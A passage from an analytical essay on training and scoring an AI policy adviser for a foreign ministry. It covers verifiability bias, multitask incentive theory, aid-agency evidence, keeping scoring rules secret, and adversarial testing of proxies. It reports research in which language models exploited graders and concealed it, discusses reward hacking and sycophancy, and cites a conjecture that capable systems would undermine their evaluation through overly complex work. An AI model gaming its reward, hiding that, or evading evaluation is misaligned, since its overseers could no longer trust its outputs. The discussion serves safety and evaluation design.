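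A ministry could avoid some of the waiting by using its archives. It could give the adviser only the documents available in 2015, ask for a recommendation, and compare the recommendation with what the partner had done by 2020. The developers would have to make sure the language model hadn't been trained on text that revealed what happened. The archives would show only how partners responded to the policies officials chose at the time, and those partners weren't trying to influence an AI adviser.

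Another solution is to replay the same situation with different decisions. Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026), in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, built a simulated food wholesaler that a language model runs for 90 days. If the model fails to deliver an order in full, the customer may order less in the following weeks. Only three of 16 leading models made more money on average than a simple fixed buying rule. Customers reacted to missed deliveries by ordering less in 323 runs. The models wrote down this connection in 69 of those runs, and in only 12 of the 69 did they protect all their customers within the next three days.

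When Bansal and colleagues rewarded a model for restocking individual products well, its daily scores rose but its 90-day profit fell, because purchases also affected delivery fees, spoilage and the cash available for other goods. They then restored saved situations from days 60 to 85 and had a model continue from each one four times. The four continuations shared the same history and random events, so any differences in final profit came from the model's later actions. They rewarded the model if it beat the profit from an earlier run.

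This training made the model more consistent. On a business it hadn't seen before, it withdrew protection from customers 1.0 times per 90-day run, down from 5.8. Profit improved by an average of $1,489, but the standard error was $1,133, so the improvement could easily be due to chance, and the business still lost money. Ninety days is also short compared with five years, and the simulated customers followed fixed rules. A ministry can't restore its partner to an earlier date and try again. It could replay a simulated partner repeatedly, but the results would depend on what the developers assumed about how the partner games the adviser's objective.

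### Paying a little early

Surrogates, redistributed rewards and simulations can help the adviser learn before the real outcome arrives, provided that partners gain little by manipulating them. One way to limit that gain is to pay a small part of the concession early and hold back the rest. In the original example, the ministry could pay 2 after one good year and 8 after five. An opportunist that left after the first payment would have spent 2 for a payment worth 1.8. If it stayed until the end, it would spend 8.2 for payments worth 6.5.

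This assumes that passing the one-year check takes a full year of good conduct. If the partner can fake the early signs for 0.5, a first payment of 2 makes faking profitable, and the ministry would have to keep the payment below about 0.56 to prevent that. The ministry should also compare each five-year outcome with what the early signs predicted. If partners with excellent first-year scores start to do poorly in year five, the early signs have probably become easier to fake, but by then four more groups of partners may have received their first payment.

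## Does rewarding verifiable results distort the advice?

Inspections, independent measurements and five-year records make the adviser's score harder to fake, but some policies produce much more of this evidence than others. A ministry can count the shells it helps a partner buy, but it will struggle to show that training the partner's junior officers, or talking quietly to the partner's opposition, strengthened the alliance. An adviser scored on what the ministry can check will tend to recommend more shells and less training, even if no partner ever games the score. This drift towards policies with checkable results is called verifiability bias.

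### The multitask model

The standard analysis comes from the economics of employment. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider a worker with several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. This may make teachers work harder, but it also gives them a reason to spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

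In the model, the employer pays α₁ for each measured unit of the first task and α₂ for each unit of the second. The worker puts more effort into a task until the extra pay no longer makes up for the extra effort. If the worker cares only about total effort, extra effort is equally burdensome on either task, so the worker will do both only if α₁ = α₂. When the employer can't measure the second task, α₂ has to be zero, and so does α₁. The employer should then pay a fixed wage, however accurately it can measure the first task. This result assumes that neglecting the unmeasured task would ruin the whole job, and that people do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus.

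Holmstrom and Milgrom use it to explain why contracts for home remodelling rarely reward builders for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. A homeowner can't easily measure attention to detail, and a builder hurrying to earn a bonus might neglect it. Commercial buyers can specify and monitor quality, and their contracts often do reward finishing on time. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge another possible explanation, which is that homeowners often change the design halfway through, and this would make a deadline clause useless.

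The best reward also depends on how the tasks affect each other. If the employer can measure the first task exactly and the second not at all, the best reward for the first is

α₁ = B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂.

B₁ and B₂ are what one more unit of each task is worth to the employer. C₂₂ is how quickly the second task gets harder as the worker does more of it, and C₁₂ is how much harder it gets as the worker does more of the first. When B₁, B₂ and C₂₂ are all 1, the best reward is 1 if C₁₂ is 0 (the tasks don't affect each other). It falls to 0.5 if C₁₂ is 0.5 (the tasks compete for the worker's attention) and rises to 1.5 if C₁₂ is −0.5 (practising one task makes the other easier).

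### How an adviser would divide ten units

The policies an AI adviser recommends compete for the ministry's money and staff, even though the adviser itself earns no wage. Suppose the ministry divides ten units of these resources between checkable and uncheckable policies, and each kind produces value equal to the square root of the units it receives. The adviser's score gives full credit for checkable value but only a fraction k for uncheckable value. With a units going to checkable policies and b to uncheckable ones, the adviser maximises √a + k√b. The score is highest when one more unit would add the same amount on either side, which happens when b = k²a.

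| Credit for uncheckable value | Checkable units | Uncheckable units | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| Half | 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| Quarter | 9.4 | 0.6 | 3.83 |
| None | 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

Giving the uncheckable side half credit produces a very lopsided plan but reduces the true value by only 5 per cent. With no credit the loss is 29 per cent, so even a crude measure of that side is much better than none. Developers would not see either loss in the score. Under half credit, for example, moving from an even split to eight and two raises the score from 3.35 to 3.54, even though the true value falls.

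The bias does more damage if the uncheckable policies are more valuable. If they produce twice as much for the same outlay, the best split is two units on checkable policies and eight on uncheckable ones, which is worth 7.07. An adviser that got no credit for uncheckable policies would still put all ten units into checkable ones, which is worth 3.16, and the ministry would get 55 per cent less than under the best split.

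### The partner's matching move

A partner that knows what the ministry measures can comply there and cheat elsewhere. For example, an agreement might have six clauses that inspectors check and four that nobody can check. An opportunist gains 3 from each clause it breaks undetected and loses 12 from each breach that inspectors catch. If they catch half the breaches of the clauses they check, breaking one of those clauses loses the opportunist 4.5 on average. It therefore keeps those six and breaks the other four, gaining 12 while its inspection record stays perfect.

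Measuring misconduct can also shift it to places where it isn't measured. Perhaps the partner has promised to stop arming a militia, to which it sends five shipments a month along a road the ministry monitors and five along an unmonitored road. If the partner moves all ten to the unmonitored road, the monitored figure falls to zero while the militia receives as much as before. The adviser's score goes up, and training teaches it to recommend the same agreement elsewhere.

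The adviser's bias and the partner's cheating therefore reinforce each other. The adviser proposes checkable clauses because they raise its score, and the opportunistic partner accepts them because it can make up its losses by cheating on clauses that can't be checked. Martinez's finding that autocracies exaggerate mainly the parts of GDP that outsiders can't check fits this pattern, although it concerns reported figures rather than compliance with agreements.

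### Evidence from foreign aid

Aid agencies have long had to show legislators what their money achieved. Andrew Natsios, a former head of the US Agency for International Development (USAID), thinks this has badly distorted their work. In *The Clash of the Counter-bureaucracy and Development* (2010), he argues that the programmes that are easiest to measure do the least to transform a country. Delivering vaccines or food produces numbers quickly, but building institutions and persuading governments to reform take years and depend on local leaders, so agencies under pressure from auditors and budget officials neglect them.

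Health programmes grew from about 6 per cent of the US foreign aid budget in 1995 to nearly 30 per cent in 2008. Programmes for good governance and the rule of law received 8 per cent in 2009, or 4 per cent excluding Iraq and Afghanistan. USAID's staff considered scholarships its most successful kind of programme. The agency awarded 17,000 to 18,000 of them in the 1980s, but fewer than 1,000 a year by 2010. Natsios blames the decline on demands for controls and measurable results that scholarships can't produce quickly.

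These figures fit his argument but don't prove it. He points out that health programmes have political advantages because no lobby opposes them, while aid to agriculture meets opposition from environmental groups and farmers at home. Spending on other programmes may also have risen even as their share fell. If the total budget doubled while health grew from 6 to 30 per cent of it, spending on everything else rose by about half. And health programmes save lives, so the shift may have been partly a good decision.

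Some of the neglected work had measurable results, but they took years to appear. In 2001, USAID's health staff told Natsios that a new network of Afghan clinics would need at least six or seven years to show measurable results. By 2008, deaths among children under five were 26 per cent lower than when the Taliban fell. A study of 20 years of USAID's democracy programmes found that they had improved democracy, often several years after the money was spent. An adviser scored every year would have learned not to recommend either kind of programme, but one scored on results several years later might not have.

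Dan Honig's *Navigation by Judgment* (2014), an early version of work that became a 2018 book, compares aid agencies more broadly. Honig assembled evaluations of more than 14,000 projects by nine agencies, covering 180 countries and 40 years, according to Devex. A Center for Global Development summary says he measured each country's unpredictability with the State Fragility Index, and the freedom agencies gave their staff with expert surveys and the agencies' own answers to a monitoring survey. He also carried out eight case studies of American and British projects in Liberia and South Africa.

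Agencies that let field staff use their judgement performed about as well in unpredictable countries as in predictable ones, while more tightly controlled agencies did worse as conditions became less predictable. Honig's *When Reporting Undermines Performance* (2018) connects the tight controls to the parliaments and executive boards that oversee the agencies. Honig's *Managing Better* (2020) adds that the need to account for performance pushes agencies towards projects whose results they can measure and report.

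This is better evidence than one administrator's experience, but the agencies graded their own projects. Generous grading by independent-minded agencies could explain why their advantage grew in fragile countries if such grading was easier where outsiders found it harder to check, but not if they were equally generous everywhere. Honig also did not assign management styles at random, so agencies with more freedom may have differed in other ways, such as the quality of their staff. He told an audience in Brussels that it was "horses for courses", and he doesn't recommend freedom for every project.

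### When unmeasured work is worse

Supporters of measurement can reply that programmes that can't be checked may be failing without anybody knowing. *When Reporting Undermines Performance* also acknowledges that staff whom managers can't easily supervise may use their freedom for their own benefit. Natsios's account shows how hard it can be to tell good work from bad without a measure. USAID's inspector general treated missed deadlines and unfinished projects as signs of mismanagement. Natsios considers such delays a normal result of letting weak local institutions run projects themselves, and either explanation could be true of a particular project.

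Uncheckable failures are also harder to correct. Suppose two policies each have an even chance of working. The checkable one is worth 3 a year if it works, the uncheckable one is worth 4, and either loses 2 a year if it fails. If the checkable policy fails, the ministry finds out after a year and cancels it, so over ten years the policy is worth 0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 2 = 14 on average. If the uncheckable policy fails, nobody notices and it runs for all ten years, so it is worth 0.5 × 40 − 0.5 × 20 = 10 on average.

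An adviser that recommends the checkable policy here is giving good advice. Verifiability bias means favouring checkable policies more than this ability to correct mistakes justifies. Even a slow check can change which policy is better. If the ministry could discover the second policy's failure after five years, that policy would be worth 15, and the adviser should recommend it.

### Training on checkable rewards

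AI developers face the same choice between rewarding what they want and rewarding what they can check. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model practises tasks that a program can grade, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with the correct one or running tests on code. The model can't raise its reward by flattering a human rater. But the program grades only what its tests cover, and code that passes them may still be insecure or impossible to maintain. Neth cites research in which language models exploited the grading of coding and problem-solving tasks and concealed it.

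Whether this training also improves advice that nobody can grade depends on C₁₂. If a model that learns to check its reasoning in mathematics also becomes more careful when advising on treaties, the two tasks reinforce each other and developers should reward the checkable one strongly. If the training mainly teaches it to give definite answers, its advice on questions without definite answers may get worse.

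Two 2026 studies from the previous section are closer to policy advice than mathematics is. *Future-as-Label* reports improved forecasts, which is encouraging for an adviser that has to judge whether a partner will ratify a treaty, but many of the ministry's questions never resolve so clearly. A simulated wholesaler lost profit when Bansal and colleagues rewarded restocking, which shows directly that a checkable reward can damage a result it leaves out.

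Testing an adviser directly on uncheckable questions is difficult because somebody would have to grade the answers. Developers could approximate such a test by withholding some checkable results from training and treating them as uncheckable. They might train an adviser only on trade and military deliveries, then test it on archived cases in which historians know whether a partner honoured its promises. If its answers improved, that would suggest that the training carries over, although these cases may differ from questions that nobody can settle.

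### Reward hacking as incomplete evaluation

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to AI systems. A system divides limited effort among several qualities, such as accuracy, clarity and safety, but its evaluators assess only some of them. Each quality has a real importance w and, if evaluated, a reward r. The parameter λ measures how far the system follows its evaluation instead of the principal's real aims. The system acts as if an evaluated quality had importance λr + (1 − λ)w and an unevaluated one had only (1 − λ)w.

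If λ is 0.5 and w and r are both 1, the two weights are 1 and 0.5. This is the half-credit case in the table, so the system would split ten units into eight and two. Wang and Huang prove that unevaluated qualities never receive more effort than they should, and that the overall result is always worse than the best available.

Wang and Huang also propose a "distortion index", which is the system's weight on a quality divided by that quality's real importance. Developers could calculate it before releasing a system and check the qualities with the highest and lowest values for problems. Wang and Huang treat an index above 1 as a sign of too much effort, but comparing the indices with one another is more reliable. In the half-credit case, the checkable side has an index of exactly 1 and still receives eight units instead of five, because the other side's index is lower.

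A second result concerns systems that use tools, such as a web browser or a database. Each tool adds a quality to evaluate, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If every pair interacts, 10 tools produce at least 55 qualities and 100 tools at least 5,050. Evaluators who could cover five qualities per tool would cover 91 per cent of the 55 but only 10 per cent of the 5,050. For a policy adviser, the tools might be tariffs, loans and joint patrols, whose combined effects are much harder to evaluate than their separate ones. But this calculation counts every quality equally, and many of the interactions may hardly matter.

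Wang and Huang's paper is purely theoretical, and its main result follows quite directly from the assumption that the evaluation ignores some qualities altogether. They argue that a single overall score can't solve the problem because one number can't represent many qualities, but the single score in the first row of the table, √a + √b, leads to the best possible split. A single score is enough if it gives every quality the right weight, though nobody knows how to calculate one for an alliance.

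Wang and Huang also conjecture, but have not proved, that a sufficiently capable system would start to undermine its evaluation, for example by producing work too complex for evaluators to assess. An adviser might do this by recommending policy packages so intricate that officials could no longer tell which parts had worked.

Researchers have shown that language models exploit incomplete rewards in coding and in simulated businesses. From those results, the multitask model and the experience of aid agencies, we can infer that a foreign ministry's adviser would neglect policies whose results cannot be verified. The inference is reasonable because the same training methods would produce the adviser. But the size of the distortion is unknown, and officials could overrule the adviser if they saw that it recommended only weapons deliveries.

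### Ways to reduce the bias

The multitask model's remedy is to weaken all incentives. In Wang and Huang's version, lowering λ from 0.5 to 0.2 changes the split from eight and two to about 6.1 and 3.9, which raises the true value from 4.24 to 4.44. Developers could try this by training the adviser less intensively on its score. But if the weaker training made all its advice more than about 4.5 per cent less effective, the ministry would be worse off. Holmstrom and Milgrom's fixed wage works because people do some work without a bonus. The equivalent for a language model is whatever useful judgement it has before training on the score.

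Neth discusses the related idea of optimising until the true result starts to get worse and then stopping. This requires somebody to notice the decline, which may take years to appear and may have other causes, such as a hostile neighbour.

A cap limits how much credit the adviser can earn from measured components. If the score stops rising once the checkable side has five units, an adviser with half credit for uncheckable value will put the other five into the uncheckable side, for a total value of 4.47. A cap of two units produces a split of two and eight, which is worth 4.24, no better than having no cap, so developers need a rough idea of the right split. A cap also doesn't help if the adviser gets no credit for uncheckable value, because it then has no reason to use the remaining units well.

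In that case the ministry could reserve a minimum share for uncheckable policies. Reserving four units would give a value of 4.45 even if they added nothing to the score, provided that officials spent them sensibly. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that restrictions can substitute for rewards when an employer can't measure performance well, and they interpret the rigid rules of bureaucracies this way. Natsios blames such rules for much of the distortion in foreign aid. The two views are compatible because rules that forbid distractions leave more time for unmeasured work, while rules that demand reports take time away from it. Natsios quotes a USAID officer who asked colleagues in the late 1980s how they spent their weeks in the field and found that routine requirements took up almost all their time.

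Officials' ratings can supply some of the missing credit. If they raised the credit for uncheckable value from none to half, the true value would go from 3.16 to 4.24. Double credit would lead to a split of two and eight, also worth 4.24, so overrating this value can do as much harm as underrating it. The adviser may also learn to impress the officials. Wang and Huang attribute sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell people what they want to hear, to raters' difficulty in telling an unwelcome truth from a pleasing mistake. The ministry could ask for ratings from officials who have no stake in the programme, and show them the results before they judge it, as in the hindsight experiment with shoppers. Honig's results suggest that officials' judgement is most useful for partners in unpredictable situations, where fixed targets work worst.

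Finally, the ministry could use separate advisers. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that an employer with two identical workers should give one the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other the hardest, and reward the first more strongly. The ministry could train one adviser with strong rewards for predicting deliveries and customs revenue, and use another, with weaker training and more human review, for advice on institutions and political relationships. Oxfam's *Book Review* of Honig's work raises a similar possibility for aid, in which agencies under close watch from Congress would keep to bednets, vaccinations and pouring concrete.

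The ministry still has to divide the ten units between the two advisers, and it should set their budgets in advance. If it gives more to whichever one can prove better results, the adviser whose results can be checked will end up with nearly everything again. Some tasks also can't be separated, as with Holmstrom and Milgrom's example of a factory worker who can always produce more by taking less care. A partner can make the same trade within a single commitment by delivering every promised patrol boat on schedule with a crew that has never been to sea.

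## Should the scoring rule be kept secret?

A partner can get away with delivering patrol boats and neglecting their crews only if it knows that the adviser counts boats. The ministry could therefore refuse to say what the adviser counts. A partner that doesn't know which proxies matter has to spread its effort across all of them or guess.

### What uncertainty does to gaming

Suppose each unit of score earns a partner one unit of access, and padding a proxy by b units costs it b²/2. A partner that knows the adviser scores only patrols will pad them by one unit, at a cost of 0.5. If it knows only that the adviser scores one of patrols, summits or trade, with equal probability, a unit of padding on any of them earns a third of a unit of access on average. The partner therefore pads each by a third of a unit, at a total cost of about 0.17. Secrecy cuts both the padding in the scored proxy and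 the money wasted on padding by two thirds.

But the ministry could achieve the same thing openly by publishing a rule that gives each of the three proxies a weight of one third. Padding any of them would again earn a third of a unit. In this example the benefit comes from having several proxies, and secrecy only spares the ministry from measuring all three.

The Kenyan phone experiment provides some field evidence for secrecy, because both the standard rule and the robust one did worse once participants knew the formula. However, the stakes were so small that participants had little reason to work out a hidden formula, and a government seeking market access would try much harder.

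### A coin toss between two known rules

Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, trace the idea of hiding a scoring rule to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study the whole syllabus if they couldn't predict the questions. They also describe American law schools that responded to a magazine's published ranking formula by cutting full-time places to raise their median test scores and creating make-work jobs for their graduates. Such cases show that people game published formulas, but not that hiding the formulas would have stopped them.

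Ederer and colleagues model a risk-averse agent with two tasks, one of which it finds easier. The principal wants a reasonable amount of both but doesn't know which one the agent finds easier. Pay rises linearly with measured performance.

Published rules do badly here. Suppose one kind of partner finds it easier to stockpile shells and another finds it easier to train officers. For each, the harder task takes λ times as much effort per unit. If the ministry rewards both tasks equally, each partner does only the easier one. To get the first kind to do both, the ministry would have to reward training λ times as much as stockpiling, but then the second kind would only train. Offering a choice between two rules doesn't help, because each partner prefers the rule that over-rewards its easier task.

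Ederer and colleagues propose tossing a coin between two payment rules after the agent has done the work. In the simplest version, one rule pays β per unit for the first task and nothing for the second, and the other does the reverse. An agent that has done only one task then has an even chance of earning nothing for it, and can insure itself by doing some of both. If it does both, the gap between its effort on the easier task and on the harder one is

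ln λ / (rβ),

where r measures how strongly it dislikes risk. With λ at 1.2 and β at 1, an agent with r at 4 does 0.23 units of the easier task and 0.19 of the harder one. With r at 1, the split is 0.31 and 0.12. Below about 0.4, the agent does only the easier task, as it would under equal published rewards.

To get this balance, the principal has to compensate the agent for the extra risk. Ederer and colleagues prove that a published rule is better if the principal already knows which task is easier, if the agent isn't risk-averse enough to do both, or if the principal's wish for balance is weaker than the agent's preference for one task. Randomising is better when the principal cares enough about balance and one of three other conditions holds: the tasks differ only slightly in difficulty, the agent is very risk-averse and measurement errors are small, or the errors are tiny or almost perfectly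 correlated. In these limiting cases, the principal does almost as well as if it knew which task the agent found easier.

A small state that depends on the ministry's market may well be risk-averse enough for the coin toss to work. It might have little effect on a large state with many trading partners, since that state may treat a lost concession as one bad result among dozens.

The agent in this model knows both payment rules and the odds, but no one knows how the coin will land. The result therefore supports a public lottery rather than a confidential formula.

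### When partners guess wrong

A partner that doesn't know the rule will try to infer it, and its mistakes can hurt the ministry too. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies a lender that makes yes-or-no decisions and has already raised its pass mark to allow for padded applications. Applicants estimate the hidden rule from a sample of earlier decisions and then adjust their applications. The paper's "price of opacity" is the lender's error rate when the rule is secret minus its error rate when applicants know the rule.

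The treaty-renewal example shows that secrecy can lead to many wrongful rejections even when applicants guess the pass mark well. Partners with a true score of at least 5 deserved renewal, nobody could profitably add more than two units, and the pass mark was 7. Suppose everyone guesses that it is 6.8. Partners with true scores between 5 and 6.8 pad their scores to 6.8 and fail, while those between 6.8 and 7 see no need to pad and also fail. If true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10, the guess is wrong only about scores between 6.8 and 7, which make up 2 per cent of the range, but the ministry wrongly rejects 20 per cent of all partners. Padding gathers partners around the guessed pass mark, so a slight underestimate can make them all fail.

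Guessing too high does less damage. If everyone thinks the pass mark is 7.2, only partners between 5 and 5.2 give up, although the others spend more than necessary.

Keeping the rule secret can change an applicant's result, because applicants then have to guess the rule. Ghalme and colleagues prove that if the share of applicants whose results change is more than twice the published rule's error rate, secrecy makes the lender less accurate. At most, secrecy corrects every mistake the published rule made, so more than half of the changed results must be new mistakes.

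They tested this on 20,222 loan requests from the lending platform Prosper, simulating how applicants would respond. When applicants had seen only a few earlier decisions, secrecy raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points, and the lender refused roughly half of the qualified applicants whom it would have approved under a published rule. Secrecy still added about 4 points when each applicant had seen 4,096 decisions.

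Secrecy doesn't always backfire, since Ghalme and colleagues also constructed a population in which it consistently reduced errors. In their model, the lender keeps using a rule designed for applicants who know it, even when it is secret. A lender that could predict applicants' guesses about the rule could design the rule around those guesses, but it would need to know what each applicant had seen. The ministry would have the same difficulty with thirty foreign governments.

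The burden of secrecy also falls unevenly. In the Prosper simulations, applicants with few social connections had less information to learn from and were more likely to be wrongly refused. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) describes a related model in which outcomes are unfair because groups see different samples of past scores. A well-staffed embassy could compare results with other governments, while a small reliable partner might have only its own. Secrecy would then widen the differences in gaming ability that make padded scores hard to interpret.

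### When publishing a weak proxy improves the evidence

*Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) shows that a decision-maker can gain from publishing a proxy even if it is very easy to fake and everyone will then fake it. In the paper's model, an employer judges applicants on education, which is costly but makes workers more productive, and on a second feature that is more common among talented applicants but doesn't make them more productive. Education is less costly for talented applicants. Nobody fakes the second feature while it is secret, because nobody knows what it is, but once the employer publishes it, everyone fakes it and it becomes useless.

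Suppose half the ministry's partners are reliable and the rest are opportunists. The ministry grants access, worth 10 to a partner, to any partner it thinks is at least 60 per cent likely to be reliable. It secretly judges reliability by whether a partner answers cables within two days, as 80 per cent of reliable partners and 20 per cent of opportunists do. Joint patrols would cost a reliable partner 5 and an opportunist 11.

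With the proxy hidden, a reliable partner already has an 80 per cent chance of access. Patrols could add at most 2 to its expected gain, so they aren't worth the 5 they require. One stable outcome is that nobody patrols and the ministry relies on the cables. Out of 100 partners, it then gives access to 40 reliable ones and 10 opportunists, and turns away 10 reliable ones.

If the ministry publishes the proxy, every partner answers promptly, and patrols become the only way to stand out. Reliable partners patrol because it costs them 5 and access is worth 10, while opportunists don't because it would cost them 11. The ministry gives access to all 50 reliable partners and nobody else, but the reliable partners' average gain falls from 8 to 5. Wang and colleagues find that applicants usually prefer secrecy when the employer prefers openness.

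Publishing the proxy works only if partners can take a costly action that is useful to the ministry or distinguishes reliable partners from opportunists. If patrols cost opportunists only slightly more than reliable partners, both may carry them out. The ministry then can't tell them apart and gains only if the patrols themselves are useful enough. If no such action is available, publishing the proxy only destroys information. Wang and colleagues also assume that partners can't discover a hidden proxy, which favours secrecy.

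### Hiding this year's rule but not last year's

The ministry might publish old rules while concealing the current one, much as universities publish last year's admission cut-offs. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, analyse this as a repeated game. Agents arrive one at a time and respond to a weighted average of past rules, in which each rule counts γ times as much as the one that followed it. In this model, there is a rule that would judge every agent correctly, and the decision-maker has to find it.

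In the worst case, hiding the current rule multiplies the decision-maker's mistakes by about 1/(1 − γ) in some settings, or about ten when γ is 0.9. In others, it multiplies them by k, the largest number of different starting profiles that agents can disguise as the same one.

There are two reasons for this. First, agents respond to an out-of-date picture of the rule. With γ at 0.9, a new rule has to be in force for seven rounds before it accounts for more than half of that picture. Second, agents disguise themselves even when it doesn't help them. An agent that knows it can't pass has no reason to change its features, so the decision-maker sees its real ones when refusing it. An agent that has misjudged the rule may disguise itself and still fail, and the decision-maker then can't tell which of k profiles it started from.

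These are worst-case bounds for rules that involve no randomness, and Shao and colleagues don't establish whether random rules would do better. Agents in their model can see every past rule, so the result applies more directly to delayed publication than to permanent secrecy.

### How a partner works out the rule

Keeping the scoring rule secret permanently is difficult because a partner can see how much access it gets. If the ministry usually follows the adviser, the partner can learn something about the adviser's formula from each quarter's access. Suppose a partner normally receives 50 units of access and suspects that three proxies affect its score. It raises one proxy per quarter and returns the others to normal, to see which ones change its access.

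| Quarter | What the partner changes | Access it receives | What it learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One extra summit | 50 | Summits don't count |
| 2 | One extra month of patrols | 56 | A month of patrols is worth 6 |
| 3 | One extra aircraft order | 52 | An order is worth 2 |

The partner can work out the whole formula in nine months by holding a summit, running a month of patrols and placing an aircraft order. In practice, access also varies for other reasons. If that variation has a standard deviation of 2, the partner would need eight quarters with an extra order and eight without, four years in all, for the effect of an order to reach twice its standard error. It could save most of that time by placing four orders at once, because the expected rise of 8 would stand out after one comparison. The difference between two quarters has a standard deviation of only about 2.8. Partners that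 shared their results would also learn faster.

The adviser could add random variation of its own to slow dishonest partners' efforts to learn the rule. But if this were the only source of noise, keeping the rule secret for twice as long would double the average squared error in the access that partners received. The ministry would then be letting chance partly determine how much access honest partners got.

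Ghalme and colleagues, for example, describe a German project that asked the public to donate their credit records so that it could reverse-engineer the secret formula of SCHUFA, the country's main credit-scoring company.

Somebody may also leak the rule. If ten people know it and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of revealing it in a given year, the chance of a leak is 40 per cent within one year and 92 per cent within five.

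If the adviser is built on a commercial language model, a partner could also buy access to the same model, submit different versions of its own record, and see which one the model rates highest. CSIS's benchmark probed models' leanings in a similar way. The ministry's own training would change some of those leanings, and it is unclear how many would remain.

Finally, the ministry has to justify its decisions. A minister who tells parliament that an ally lost access because it cancelled its patrols reveals part of the rule. Wang and colleagues cite the European Union's data-protection regulation, under which people can demand human intervention or an explanation when an automated system uses their personal data to make a decision. A foreign government has no such right, but its ambassador can ask for an explanation, and an ally that never gets one may stop trying to improve.

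### Why honest partners need to know what counts

A costly signal works only if the sender expects somebody to read it. In the patrol example, a reliable partner paid 1 a month and an opportunist paid 2 a month for five months to qualify for a concession worth 10.

Suppose the ministry now says that it will reward one of three costly acts, but not which one. All three have the same costs and the same threshold. A reliable partner that patrols for five months has a one-in-three chance of having chosen the right act, so its expected gain is 3.3, less than the cost of 5. Performing all three would cost 15. Both the partner and the opportunist therefore do nothing, and the ministry can no longer tell them apart. If the threshold is also secret, the partner can't work out whether signalling is worthwhile.

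A partner that intends to cheat may have an advantage in this situation. It can try one easy gesture after another until something works, while an honest partner that already meets its commitments may see no reason to experiment.

A public lottery avoids this problem. Suppose the ministry announces that it will draw one of the three acts at random after the quarter ends, and will give the concession to any partner that has done at least two months' worth of that act. Doing all three guarantees the concession, and costs a reliable partner 6 and an opportunist 12. Reliable partners do all three, while opportunists do none because even a single act would cost them 4 for an expected gain of 3.3. The partners still don't know which act will count, but they know enough to decide whether to signal.

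### Designs between secrecy and full disclosure

Cryptographers hold that a cipher should remain secure even if an enemy knows everything about it except the key, which the user can easily change. The ministry can apply a similar test by asking whether a scoring system would still work if a partner obtained the developers' files.

| Design | What an honest partner knows | What a partner gains from the files |
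|---|---|---|
| Publish the kinds of evidence but not the weights | Which acts can help it | It can concentrate on the proxies that pay best |
| Rotate proxies on a secret schedule | Which acts may count at some point | It can prepare only for the next proxy |
| Draw audits at random from a published list | Every act and its chance of counting | Nothing, if the draw comes after it has acted |
| Score mainly the weakest of several published measures | The whole rule | Nothing |

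Publishing the kinds of evidence lets honest partners know that patrols can help them, even if they can't tell how much. *Partial Fairness Awareness* (Lv, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examines a similar compromise for decisions such as hiring, in which the decision-maker publishes a set of possible fairness rules but hides the one in force. In the paper's model, complete secrecy means that fewer qualified applicants succeed and that applicants spend more on changing their applications. With partial disclosure, applicants learn from each decision, and their beliefs converge on the true rule. Lv and colleagues count this as an advantage because applicants can then adapt to the real standard, but for the ministry it means that the weights won't stay hidden.

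Keeping the weights secret is a reasonable extra precaution if the developers chose them assuming that partners will learn them. If the weights work only while partners don't know them, the first partner to work them out by experiment will have an advantage over the others.

Secret rotation is weaker. If the schedule leaks, a partner can neglect every proxy that isn't due, just as it could exploit a known scoring date. Even without a leak, each change leaves honest partners working from an outdated understanding of the rule, as in Shao and colleagues' model. Frequent rotation also interrupts the records that the ministry needs to judge whether a proxy still predicts good conduct. The ministry could remove the schedule by choosing each quarter's proxy at random after the quarter ends, but rotation would then be the same as the public lottery.

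Random audits remain the most effective after the rule is disclosed, because the items to be measured aren't chosen until the draw. They also save money, since the ministry measures only the items it draws. Ederer and colleagues find that rewarding fewer items encourages more balanced effort but exposes the agent to more risk. If the ministry drew a single item, a partner that had met nine of its ten commitments would fail one time in ten, even if the missed commitment was minor. Drawing three items and averaging the results would make the missed commitment count for less when it was drawn.

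Ederer and colleagues also consider a principal that chooses between the two payment rules after seeing the results. The principal will pick the cheaper one, which gives more weight to whichever task the agent did less well. This encourages at least as much balance as the coin toss and imposes less risk. The ministry could get a similar effect without discretion by announcing that it will score partners mainly on their weakest measure. However, the score would depend heavily on the accuracy of that one measurement, so an honest partner could lose its access because of a cloudy satellite image or a miscounted depot.

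Neither a lottery nor a weakest-measure rule can make up for a poor list. If a partner can fake each of ten items for 0.5, it can fake all ten for 5 and still profit from a concession worth 10. The ministry needs to include some items that an opportunist would find expensive, and to list the crews as well as the boats.

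## How can the evidence be tested against counterparties who adapt?

A ministry can only estimate which items on its list would be hard for an opportunist to provide. Before anyone relies on the adviser, its developers can test those estimates by building a simulated partner that tries to gain as much access as it can with as little real loyalty as possible.

### A test procedure

The developers would work through six steps:

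1. Fix the adviser, its proxies and their weights, so that nothing changes during the test.
2. Give a simulated opportunist a goal (market access), a budget, a list of possible acts with their costs, and the scoring rule, since real partners can often work it out.
3. Let the opportunist try thousands of plans, see what the adviser recommends after each, and keep the most profitable.
4. Measure how much its score and access rose, what it spent, and how much harm the plan did to the ministry.
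5. Revise the proxies or weights to remove the weakness.
6. Repeat the search with a fresh opponent that isn't committed to the old tricks.

The main result is the adviser's exploitability, which is the most a counterparty can gain, after costs, compared with honest conduct. Honest conduct here means doing what it would have done if nobody were scoring it, and reporting it truthfully. For a budget B,

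E(B) = max [V(a) − V(h) − c(a)], over all plans a with c(a) ≤ B,

where V(a) is the value of the access that plan a secures, V(h) is the value of the access that honest conduct secures, and c(a) is the extra cost of the plan.

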